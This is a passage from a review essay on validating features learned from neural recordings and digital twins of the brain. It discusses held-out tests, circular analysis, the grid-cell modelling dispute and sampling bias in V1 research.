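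DUNL had more trouble separating components in the calcium recordings. The components meant to represent value did not by themselves track reward size better than the average signal. DUNL did better only when the researchers added back the component meant to be independent of reward size. Calcium signals fade slowly, so the response to the cue overlaps with the response to the reward. POYO+ also uses calcium signals, but an SAE trained on separate time steps cannot model this overlap.

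Later uses of DUNL have less to check its features against. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice* gives DUNL the times of the odour pulses, so they can't be used to test what it learns. In *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine signals from a mouse exploring objects in a box. Based on reconstruction error and stability, they chose one kernel for the ventral striatum and two for the dorsal striatum. This agrees with their hypothesis that only the dorsal part mixes value with other signals, but the number of kernels doesn't show what any of them represents. Ba, who helped to develop DUNL, notes that a person usually has to label the components and asks, "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?"

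### Sparse factors without event times

*Sparse component analysis* (Musacchio, 2026) explains a method from a 2026 paper in Neuron by Zimnik and colleagues. The method looks for factors that are shared by many neurons and active only some of the time. Rotated factors would reconstruct the activity equally well, so the method chooses one set by preferring factors that are active briefly. It relies on the idea that separate computations in the brain often happen at different times. If two computations always ran together, sparsity in time would give little reason to separate them.

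*NLDisco* (Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina) applies SAEs and related sparse models directly to neural recordings, and looks for latents that correspond to an animal's behaviour or surroundings. The paper reports that the method recovers the true features of a synthetic dataset. Applying it to the Allen recordings of V1 would be a stricter test for orientation features than the POYO+ test, because the activity would not first pass through a network trained to predict the direction of the gratings.

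## Checks against measurements kept out of training

A held-out measurement is a biological measurement that researchers used neither to train a model nor to choose its features. If a feature agrees with such a measurement, the training objective can't have directly forced the agreement. Freeman and colleagues' direction-tuned latents proved little, because POYO+ had been trained to predict direction. The Cre line was a better test because it was not used in training.

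### What to hold out

Nearly everyone who models neurons tests the model on new stimuli of the same kind used in training, such as unseen clips from the same film library. This catches overfitting, but a model can still pass by relying on regularities found only in those films.

A harder test is to show the same neurons a different kind of stimulus. For example, researchers can use a model trained on films to predict responses to gratings, then compare the predicted and measured tuning curves neuron by neuron. This tests only the model's output, so a model could pass even if its hidden units had no recognizable tuning, provided the last layer combined them correctly.

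Recordings from other cells in the same circuit test a network's hidden units. The retina's output cells, called ganglion cells, get their input through several kinds of interneuron. A network trained only on ganglion cell recordings is not given the interneurons' responses, so if its hidden units respond like interneurons, the training data did not specify that match.

Of the held-out measurements, anatomy differs most from the training data. Electron microscope images don't share the noise of calcium recordings, so that noise is unlikely to create a match. But a cell's shape can't be compared directly with its tuning curve, so researchers have to train a classifier to predict one from the other, and the classifier can use anything that happens to vary with shape.

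Recordings from other cells are therefore probably the best check on learned features, followed by anatomy, then the same neurons' responses to new stimuli. Responses to new stimuli still give the most exact comparison, often measured in degrees, and it would make little sense to look for features in a digital twin that failed that comparison.

### A digital twin trained on films

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built digital twins of the mouse visual cortex in two stages. They first trained a shared network, the core, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice that were watching films. They then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to new mice. For each neuron $n$, the fitted parts include a position in the visual field and 512 weights $w^n$, and the predicted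 response is

$$r^n = \exp(h \cdot w^n + b^n),$$

where $h$ is the core's output at that position, also 512 numbers, and $b^n$ is a constant. Smaller modules account for eye movements, running and pupil size.

All the training stimuli were films. To test orientation tuning, Wang and colleagues showed noise patterns moving in 16 directions to three new mice, recorded about 30,000 neurons in four visual areas, and gave the same patterns to the twins. Their selectivity index, which they call OSI, uses the whole tuning curve and is what other papers call the gOSI. For the 11% of neurons with a gOSI above 0.5 in the twin, the median difference between predicted and measured preferred orientation was 4 degrees. For the 43% with a gOSI above 0.3, it was 7 degrees. Random guesses would give a median of 45 degrees.

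*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* describes a separate validation in three further recordings. For 95% of cells with a global orientation selectivity index (gOSI) above 0.25, the predicted preferred orientation was within 19.7 degrees of the measured one, compared with 22% expected by chance. The paper's preprint reports that more than half of the neurons in the project's main dataset exceeded this threshold.

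The agreement is impressive for a model that had never been shown such patterns or given an orientation label. But Wang and colleagues selected neurons by their selectivity in the twin, so a neuron that is sharply tuned in the mouse is left out if the twin predicts a flat curve. The 4-degree figure is therefore like a detector's precision, since it shows that the twin is usually right when it predicts strong tuning. Measuring recall would require selecting neurons by their measured tuning. Some of the 4 degrees must also come from noise in the recordings, and comparing two halves of the recorded trials would show how much.

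The twins also predicted where in the visual field each neuron responds. For neurons with strong spatial tuning in the twin, the median error was about 2 degrees. Most neurons had only weak spatial tuning to the flashing dots used in this test.

The transfer to new mice is the study's closest test of internal features. With 16 minutes of film from a new mouse, twins that used the frozen core predicted responses to drifting striped patches with a median correlation above 0.55, after correction for noise. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of film to do as well. The core's 512 outputs are evidently useful for describing neurons in animals it was not trained on. This doesn't mean that any single output corresponds to something in the brain, because rotating the outputs and their weights together would give equally good predictions.

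### Predicting cell type and location

The MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then imaged the same cubic millimetre of cortex with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues fitted a digital twin to this mouse and asked whether a neuron's 512 weights, which summarise what it responds to, could predict its anatomy.

A logistic regression on the neurons' weights identified which of four visual areas a neuron was in with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%) and which of 11 excitatory cell types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). Both figures are averages over the classes. The weights therefore contain some anatomical information.

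The Stanford news article *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) reports that researchers verified both the locations and the cell types against electron microscopy. The paper by Wang and colleagues mentions microscopy only as the source of the cell types. In their other recordings, they used responses to moving bars to draw the boundaries between brain areas. If the boundaries in this mouse came from the same method, the area labels are partly functional, so they don't provide a purely anatomical test.

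Depth is a more serious problem for the cell types. Different types lie at different depths, and two-photon images get noisier with depth, so a classifier could tell types apart by how noisy the recordings are. To check this, the researchers fitted one classifier to depth alone and another to depth and weights together, and the second fitted significantly better ($p < 10^{-9}$). But they fitted both to all the data. The weights add 5,120 coefficients (512 for each of ten comparisons between types) and there were at most 16,561 neurons. With so many coefficients per neuron, the standard test tends to give p-values that are too small. The researchers also don't report the accuracy of the depth-only classifier, so we can't tell how much of the 32% depends on depth. Comparing the two classifiers on neurons left out of the fitting would resolve both problems.

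Other results from the same mouse make it less likely that the weights reflect only noise. When the researchers recorded a neuron twice, its two sets of weights were more similar to each other than the weights of different nearby neurons were. V1 neurons connected by synapses also tend to prefer similar orientations in the twin.

### Interneurons from other retinas

The retina is a good place to compare hidden units with cells because physiologists know its layers well and can record from its interneurons. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* used ganglion cell recordings to infer components consistent with the known anatomy of bipolar cells, which carry signals from photoreceptors to ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) later fitted a two-stage model to salamander ganglion cells in *Inferring hidden structure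 in multilayered neural circuits* and found that its hidden units also resembled bipolar cells.

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, compared such units with recorded cells. They trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells to 50 minutes of jittering photographs. Each of the two hidden layers had eight types of unit, each repeated across the visual field. The researchers compared these units with interneurons recorded from other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells (which carry signals sideways) and 10 cells that could have been either. They gave the network the flickering checkerboard shown to those retinas and looked for the unit that correlated best with each interneuron. The interneurons, the animals and the stimulus were all new to the network.

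Correlating the recorded interneurons with one another gave an estimate of how high a correlation to expect between a network unit and a cell. The best match between a unit and a cell was about as good as the best match between two cells. Units that matched a real interneuron well also tended to reappear in networks fitted to different retinas.

The standard of comparison may be too low, however. The recordings came from other studies and were mostly of cells that respond to darkening. If the collection contained only one cell of some type, its best match would be a cell of a different type, with a lower correlation than two cells of the same type would have. The procedure also used the same data to pick the best of 16 unit types, at the best position, and to score it. One could instead choose the unit on half of each recording and score it on the other half. Running the same search on an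 untrained network would show how much of the correlation comes from the architecture, which the researchers designed with the retina's layers in mind.

The network also got several things wrong:

- The units' receptive fields had surrounds that were systematically too strong.
- The network did not distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole scene, as real ganglion cells do. The photographs contained no moving objects, and networks trained on films of swimming fish did show this response.
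- It could not reproduce anything slower than 400 milliseconds, the length of its filters, and so missed the retina's slower adaptation to contrast.
- A single unit could excite some cells and inhibit others, while most retinal interneurons do only one or the other.
- All signals passed through the second hidden layer, although real bipolar cells also connect directly to ganglion cells.

The missing response to moving objects matters most for checking learned features. If a network's features lack a known property, the training stimuli may never have required it. Networks trained on the flickering checkerboard also failed to reproduce the burst that ganglion cells fire when a regular series of flashes skips one, but networks trained on photographs did reproduce it.

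### A network built from the fly's wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a model from anatomy and kept all the neural recordings for testing. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with connections based on electron microscopy of the fruit fly. Microscopy doesn't reveal how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse, so the researchers set these 734 unknown values by training the network to estimate motion in films. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

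Each unit in this network represents a particular cell type, so there is no need to search for the best match. Physiologists had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light or to dark. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells are selective for the direction of moving edges and that the cells that feed them are not.

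The 32 correct predictions are weak evidence for the training, because networks with the same wiring and random values for the unknown parameters also predicted the preference for light or dark accurately. That result mostly confirms that the measured wiring and synapse signs are enough to predict this preference. Direction selectivity is better evidence for the training, since the random networks predicted it poorly. However, the researchers chose the task knowing that this circuit detects motion, so the earlier physiology was not entirely held out.

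Among the detailed errors, the best group of models predicted that a cell type called Tm4 is excited by a flash of light, when the real cell prefers dark. The 50 models also disagreed about T4c, which responds to upward motion in the fly. They fell into three groups:

| T4c in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
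| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The ranking is right, but a model can get T4c's preferred direction backwards and do only 0.4% worse on the task. Across all 50 models, the correlation between task performance and realistic direction selectivity was 0.60, which leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained. In the models with the reversed direction, two of T4c's input types, Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. A single measurement of T4c would therefore have been enough to reject those models and correct the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9.

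### Eight digital twins of the same mice

In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) examined how much the hidden units can vary among models trained on the same neurons. They used V1 recordings from three mice running freely in an arena, along with films of what the mice could see. Each model, or digital twin, passed five frames through an image network, the encoder, which reduced each frame to 108 numbers. A recurrent layer of 512 units then combined the frames, and a final layer predicted each neuron's next response. The researchers tried eight encoders and trained each from three random starts. One encoder was a small convolutional network from an earlier digital twin, and the others were standard image classifiers adapted to the task.

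They then froze the twins and trained linear decoders on the hidden activity. One decoder sorted gratings into eight orientations, so chance was 0.125. A second detected a faint striped patch, and a third classified the direction in which a field of dots was moving. Chance was 0.5 for both. The contrast and motion scores are averages over a range of difficulties.

| Encoder | Neural prediction (correlation) | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
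|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.906 | 0.562 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 0.557 |
| ResNet | 0.484 | 0.615 | 0.868 | 0.515 |
| MobileNet | 0.473 | 0.620 | 0.820 | 0.505 |
| EfficientNet | 0.466 | 0.548 | 0.880 | 0.514 |
| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 | 0.785 | 0.506 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.865 | 0.545 |
| ShuffleNet | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.704 | 0.510 |

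Twins that predicted neurons better generally did better on the other tasks too. The correlation with neural prediction was 0.88 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.69 for motion, though the motion correlation was not significant. With only eight encoders, a single one can change a correlation substantially. Without ShuffleNet, the orientation correlation in the table falls to 0.68 and is no longer significant.

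The top two rows have almost equal prediction scores, 0.533 and 0.527, but their orientation scores are 0.614 and 0.776. SqueezeNet's orientation score varied a lot between its three starts, with a standard deviation of 0.091, so this gap alone is not conclusive. RegNet and AlexNet differ by only 0.003 in prediction but by 0.196 in orientation. The test gratings were fainter, noisier and blurrier than those used to train the decoder, so a low orientation score may mean that the orientation signal is present but easily disrupted by noise.

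Lima and colleagues also measured the tuning of the encoder's 108 outputs with static gratings. The average gOSI was about 0.30 and the preferred spatial frequency averaged 0.084 cycles per degree, both broadly compatible with mouse V1. The distributions of all the tuning measures differed between encoders, including the F1/F0 ratio and the contrast at which a unit reaches half its maximum response. The researchers use the biological values as reference ranges and warn that they are not evidence of one-to-one equivalence between hidden units and neurons.

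The gOSI and F1/F0 values can also be misleading for other reasons. The outputs can be negative, and the researchers averaged them over phase and subtracted each curve's minimum before computing the gOSI. The averaging can hide a unit's tuning, and the subtraction can make a barely modulated unit look selective. Adding a constant to an output changes its F0, but the recurrent layer can cancel the constant with its own offsets, so two twins that behave identically can have very different F1/F0 ratios.

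The average gOSI also correlated only weakly (0.31) with how well orientation could be decoded. This is unsurprising, because most of the encoders end with a linear step and the recurrent layer begins with one. The network could therefore mix the 108 outputs in almost any way, which would change their gOSIs but not its predictions or the information available to a linear decoder.

Contrast tuning correlated more strongly with performance. Encoders detected the patch better when their units needed a higher contrast to reach half of their maximum response ($r = 0.83$). This is surprising, because units with a low half-maximum contrast respond more to faint patterns. The result was one of roughly a dozen correlations between tuning and performance, so it needs repeating with more encoders.

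### What a prediction score leaves open

Suppose that the last layer of a digital twin multiplies its hidden activity $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Wh = (WA^{-1})(Ah).$$

A model with hidden activity $h$ and weights $W$ makes the same predictions for every stimulus as a model with hidden activity $Ah$ and weights $WA^{-1}$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. Even a perfect prediction score would therefore not show which units, or which directions in activity space, correspond to anything in the brain.

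Good predictions do guarantee that some information is present. In the twin that Wang and colleagues built, a neuron's predicted response depends on the image only through $h$. If the twin correctly predicts that the neuron prefers vertical to horizontal, then $h$ must differ between vertical and horizontal images. Orientation would therefore be a fair positive control for an SAE trained on the core's outputs, because those outputs are known to contain orientation information that did not come from labels. Researchers already use such twins to look for new kinds of selectivity, as in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

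An average prediction score can also hide what is missing from the population as a whole. In large populations, the variance of the $k$-th largest principal component often falls off roughly as

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}.$$

Earlier recordings of mouse V1 gave an $\alpha$ close to 1. With 512 dimensions and $\alpha = 1$, the ten largest components hold 43% of the variance, whereas with $\alpha = 2$ they hold 94%. A model that reproduced only those ten components of the V1 population would miss the other 502, but if the ten held 43% of each neuron's variance, the model's predictions would still correlate with the neurons' noise-free responses at about 0.66.

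According to Lima and colleagues, *Beyond single neurons* (Liscai, Luconi and colleagues, 2025) found that digital twins can predict single neurons well while the predicted population responses have the wrong geometry. Making the geometry more like that of V1 required an extra term in the training objective and lowered the prediction score.

Lima and colleagues applied the same measure to the 512 hidden units of the recurrent layer. Every encoder had a steeper spectrum than V1, but those that predicted neurons better had flatter spectra, closer to the biological value ($r = -0.81$). This need not conflict with the earlier result, because Lima and colleagues compared the hidden layers of different architectures, while the earlier study changed the training objective to alter the output. A better architecture could improve both prediction and geometry, even though forcing the geometry of a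 given network reduces its accuracy somewhat.

Wiring data can constrain a model's hidden units much more than prediction can. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this using artificial networks, trained to recognise handwritten digits, as stand-ins for brains. They copied which units in each network were connected, but not how strongly, and trained the copy on the same task. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the responses of corresponding units in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections, it fell to 0.38. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised it above 0.9 at every density. The digital twins of mouse cortex don't use wiring data to constrain their hidden units, so there is little reason to expect those units to match particular neurons, however accurate the twins' predictions are.

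## Why a match with known tuning can prove little

The more often a bad method would return features with clean orientation peaks, the less our confidence in a sparse autoencoder should rise when it returns them.

### The arithmetic of a match

Call a method sound ($S$) if its features reflect real structure in the activity and unsound ($U$) if they don't, and let $M$ be a match with known tuning. Bayes' rule gives

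$$\frac{P(S\mid M)}{P(U\mid M)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(U)}\times\frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(M\mid U)}.$$

The match contributes only the last fraction. The pass rates below are invented for illustration, and both rows start from a 50% belief that the method is sound.

| Test | Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some features are tuned to orientation | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
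| A stricter test | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Passing the easy test barely changes our belief that a method is sound, though failing it counts against the method. Passing the stricter test is much more informative, even though sound methods fail it 40% of the time. The stricter test might, for example, require the features to predict preferred angles measured in new animals.

It would take more than ten independent passes on the easy test to equal one pass on the stricter test, and the passes are unlikely to be independent. If a method passes because one layer is full of orientation-tuned units, it will pass again in the next layer for the same reason.

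How much a match with known tuning proves depends mostly on how often unsound methods also produce one. Researchers can estimate this rate by testing deliberately unsound methods, such as an untrained network or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with frozen random weights. These methods may pass because random wiring alone can make a cell selective.

### How known structure comes back as a finding

Several common practices make unsound methods more likely to pass a check against known tuning. The most direct is training on labels. Freeman and colleagues found direction-tuned latents in POYO+, which was trained this way.

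The choice of stimuli can also make a match weak evidence. Suppose texture accounts for 99% of the variance in a feature's responses to photographs and orientation for 1%. If a set of gratings varies only in orientation, orientation accounts for all the variance in the feature's responses to them. The feature can then correlate perfectly with an orientation-tuned neuron, however weak those responses are. Reporting how much orientation contributes to the feature's responses to photographs would expose the problem.

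Researchers can also adjust the analysis until the expected result appears. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* discusses the "vibration of the effect", meaning how much a result changes with arbitrary choices in the analysis. An SAE involves many such choices, including the layer, dictionary size, sparsity and random seed. If each of 20 settings had an independent 5% chance of producing a convincing match by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Other effects are more predictable. A larger dictionary can give narrower tuning curves, as the example of the circle of orientations showed, so a researcher could choose the size that gives the widths found in V1.

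These problems are harder to detect when a paper leaves out the features that didn't match. If 1% of an SAE's 2,048 latents looked like oriented filters by chance, that would be about 20, enough to fill a figure. Readers need to know how many features the researchers examined and what the unmatched ones looked like.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a broader form of the problem, in which circular reasoning makes existing knowledge look like a new discovery. He estimates that it affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. He suggests building the existing knowledge into a benchmark model and testing the proposed discovery against it. For learned features of V1, the benchmark could include orientation and spatial frequency, and the features would have to explain something it doesn't.

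### Selecting and scoring on the same data

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined double dipping, the mistake of using the same data to select neurons or voxels and then to measure the effect in them. Selection favours units whose noise happens to fit the hypothesis, so the measured effect is too large unless the measurement is statistically independent of the selection rule.

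In one example, people in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels in the inferior temporal cortex that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones, so the training and test data appeared to be separate. The classifier identified both the object category and the task with over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When the researchers selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy for the task fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The original analysis could not distinguish the real category finding from the false task finding.

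Strict statistics during selection don't prevent the error. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located it by comparing A with D, with a correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. The second comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true difference was zero. The selected region was roughly right, but voxels at its edges were included partly because their noise was high in condition A.

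Of 134 brain imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 42% contained at least one such analysis, and another 14% gave too little detail to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues thought the main claims of some of these papers could still be right, since the distortion may often be small or affect only a side result.

Sorting neurons causes a similar problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of grouping neurons by their activity before an experimental manipulation. Activity in the low group then seems to increase, because some of those neurons were low only by chance and would have risen without any manipulation.

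Searching many features for the best match to a neuron can produce a high correlation by chance. If the responses of 2,048 features to eight gratings were independent random numbers, the best match to any given neuron would typically have a correlation of about 0.93. With 40 gratings it would still be about 0.5. Researchers usually select the match on half of the trials and score it on the other half, but this removes only the part of the match that comes from noise in the neuron. A frozen network responds to each grating the same way every time, and the neuron's true tuning doesn't change either, so an accidental resemblance between them remains in the second half. To detect it, researchers have to score the pair on stimuli that they didn't use to choose it.

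### Grid cells and the networks said to produce them

A long dispute about models of navigation shows how hard it can be to tell whether known tuning emerged from training or came from the design. A grid cell fires whenever an animal is at one of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor, each with six equally distant neighbours. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, where place cells fire at one or a few places. Grid cells form modules in which all cells share the same lattice spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next.

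Many researchers think that grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. To test this idea, modellers train a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one time step to the next. The network receives a starting position and a series of velocities, and learns to output its current position in some code. The modellers then plot where in the simulated room each hidden unit is active. If a lattice appeared without anyone building it in, this would be evidence that the brain has grid cells because it path-integrates.

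Dorrell and Whittington review these networks in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026). Cueva and Wei found units with grids, though the grids were often square. Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a larger network, but critics argued that these units resembled grid cells no more than smoothed random noise does. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported that networks trained to path-integrate with non-negative activity develop hexagonal grids, and offered a mathematical explanation.

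*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) reported grids in an image network that navigated by vision and had no memory, so it could not have been integrating its movements. The grids were hexagonal only when the learning rate was low and the limit on the size of each training update was strict. With looser settings, they were square. These results already suggested that a grid pattern was weak evidence for path integration in particular.

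### What happened when the design changed

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, varying the architecture, nonlinearity, optimiser, loss, random seed and the code in which the network had to report its position. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which favoured the original claim.

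They scored each hidden unit by how well its activity map matched itself after a 60-degree rotation, as a hexagonal lattice does. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit's score passed a threshold. Most of the networks estimated position to within 10 cm in a room 2.2 metres wide, but few had any grid-like units.

Whether the networks developed grids depended on the position code they were trained to output. Networks trained to output plain coordinates, distance and angle, or the activity of artificial place cells with a simple Gaussian bump learned the task without developing grids. Grids appeared when each artificial place cell's bump was surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which real place cells don't have.

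Even the kind of ring affected whether grids appeared. The earlier papers described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used a difference of softmaxes, which rescales each set of bumps to a fixed total. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grids appeared. In a dense search of nearby heights and widths, only one run out of 1,086 scored better than the softmax version, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different seeds scored poorly.

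The reason for this sensitivity is that the target itself can favour one spatial scale. Let a place cell's central bump have height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, and let the inhibitory bump have height $\alpha_I$ and width $\sigma_I$. In two dimensions, the target's power at spatial frequency $k$ is proportional to

$$\left(\alpha_E\sigma_E^2 e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I^2 e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}\right)^2.$$

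With no inhibition, the power is greatest at $k=0$, which corresponds to uniform activity rather than a repeating pattern. If the inhibitory bump is twice as wide as the central one and equally high, the power at $k=0$ is about 100 times the power at the next peak, so uniform activity still dominates. But if the inhibitory bump is a quarter as high at the same width, the two terms cancel exactly at $k=0$, and the power peaks at a wavelength of about $6.5\,\sigma_E$, or 78 cm for a bump width of 12 cm. Rescaling each set of bumps to the same total produces roughly this cancellation, which explains why the softmaxes mattered. According to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, non-negative activity then favours combining waves of this length into a hexagonal lattice.

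The researcher therefore sets the grid spacing by choosing $\sigma_E$, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing did grow with $\sigma_E$. Each network also learned only one module, whereas animals have several. When the researchers gave the artificial place cells varied widths and several firing places each, as real ones have, the networks still path-integrated accurately, but the grids disappeared.

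Other researchers had reported that networks of this kind could predict recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice could. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that these networks score well partly because their activity has more dimensions, which gives a linear regression more independent predictors. Across combinations of architecture and nonlinearity, networks with higher-dimensional activity tended to predict the recordings better. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this correlation is not strong evidence, and they could not check the original analysis because its code was not public.

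### The reply and where the dispute stands

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results agreed with their published theory. They argued that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when the theory predicts them, and only then. On this view, Schaeffer and colleagues had mostly trained networks in which the theory didn't predict grids.

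In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that this conceded their main point, because a theory about the spatial frequencies in the target isn't a theory of path integration. The original group had itself shown that a simple autoencoder can develop grids from the same targets without a velocity signal. Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed that the theory reliably predicts when grids appear, because many networks that met its conditions had none.

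The two groups also disagreed about whether simple Gaussian place cells can produce lattices. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group released code that produced square lattices from Gaussian targets, using a different architecture that randomly switched off half of the units in one layer at each training step. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices vanished when they reduced this dropout or changed the learning rate or optimiser, although the network still path-integrated well. They then tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm in the original architecture and found no more grid structure than in filtered random noise.

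Sorscher's group had shown that grids obtained with the softmax targets were robust to changes in bump width between 11 and 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues tested widths from 8 to 20 cm and found that the grids were highly sensitive to width. Both groups could be right about the range they tested, so calling the result "robust" means little unless the range is given.

Dorrell and Whittington are less troubled by the sensitivity to settings, because the theory may only hold within a certain range that could include the brain. They reject the version of the theory without path integration because it produces grids at two orientations 30 degrees apart, which recordings don't show. Networks that also have to path-integrate produce a module with aligned axes, so path integration seems to contribute to the alignment, even if it doesn't create the lattice.

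A reviewer of their paper raised an objection that applies well beyond grid cells. If modellers use one network both to argue that grid cells serve path integration and to find the settings that produce grid cells, they will tend to choose the settings that give the expected answer. I think this objection still holds despite Dorrell and Whittington's defence. A narrow range of settings doesn't make a theory false, but if researchers chose the range because it gave lattices, the lattices can't also count as a successful prediction.

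A second reviewer mentioned a better kind of evidence. A 2025 study found small but consistent differences in orientation and spacing between grid cells in the same module, and Sorscher's network produced variation that loosely resembled them. Even a loose match is informative here, because the network's designers presumably did not choose its settings to produce this variation. Older models, in which hand-designed connections produce the lattice, passed a clearer test of this kind. They predicted that grid cells would keep their relations to one another across environments and behavioural states, and later experiments confirmed it.

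### Place cells from compression alone

Place cells are even easier to produce than grid cells. In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on pictures taken at random positions in four virtual environments. One kind only had to reconstruct the pictures, while the other also had a penalty that pushed its units to be active on different pictures, which made the activity sparse.

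Most units in the sparse autoencoders were active in one or two small areas of the environment, much like place cells, while units in the ordinary autoencoders were active almost everywhere. A linear decoder could read position equally well from both kinds of autoencoder. The sparse autoencoders had only divided the same information among their units differently.

Amil and colleagues conclude that sparse compression is enough to produce place cells, and connect this with the hippocampus's role in remembering events. They shuffled the pictures during training, so the network couldn't have used movement or the order of events. They also list earlier models that developed similar units by learning to predict the next input or by keeping their activity stable over time. If several objectives produce place-like units, finding such units doesn't show which objective the hippocampus uses.

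A sparse autoencoder also produces the match almost automatically. A sparse unit responds to a small set of similar pictures, which usually come from nearby positions. Amil and colleagues found the same effect with sound, where each sparse unit responded to a narrow band of frequencies. Localised tuning along a smoothly varying property may therefore reflect the sparsity penalty more than the data.

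### A biased reference

Researchers' knowledge of V1 tuning depends partly on how they studied it. Nine years after their work on sparse coding, Olshausen and Field (2005) argued in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* that the standard picture of V1 rested on a biased choice of neurons, stimuli and theories.

An electrode outside the cell picks up large neurons more easily than small ones, and an experimenter who advances it until a neuron responds will miss neurons that rarely fire. If neurons' average firing rates followed an exponential distribution, for example, and experimenters missed every neuron that fired below the population's mean rate, they would record only 37% of the population.

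Physiologists mostly tested neurons with spots, bars and gratings. These stimuli are enough to characterise a neuron that adds up light in a roughly linear way, but they may never activate one that responds to a particular combination of edges. Physiologists then used the responses to sort neurons into simple and complex cells, and modellers tried to explain those categories. Olshausen and Field argued that models built this way did much worse on responses to natural scenes.

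They estimated that experimenters had sampled about 40% of the neurons in V1, and that models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in their responses under natural conditions. Multiplying the two gives 12 to 16%, so about 85% of what V1 does remained unexplained. The calculation is crude because it counts all neurons outside the sample as unexplained, although some may well behave like those inside it, and because the percentage of variance explained is only a rough measure of understanding.

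Large imaging surveys have since reduced the bias in the choice of neurons. They support part of Olshausen and Field's suspicion, at least in mice, since the largest class of neurons in the Allen Institute's survey responded reliably to none of its stimuli. Digital twins trained on films have also made it practical to search for a neuron's preferred stimulus without starting from gratings. But a twin can only generalise from the stimuli it was trained on, and nobody knows how many neurons in the unresponsive class would respond to other stimuli.

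This bias can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose that 15% of the real features in a recording are oriented edges and the rest are undescribed. A perfect method would return 15% oriented edges. A method that produced mostly oriented edges from any data might return 90% and score far higher on a test that counts matches. The share of matched features is a poor score because we don't know what share to expect.

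### Tuning curves for a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided the problem of an incomplete reference by studying a system designed by people. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in several early home computers. The simulation covered all 3,510 transistors in a reconstruction of the chip, so they could record the state of every one without noise. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

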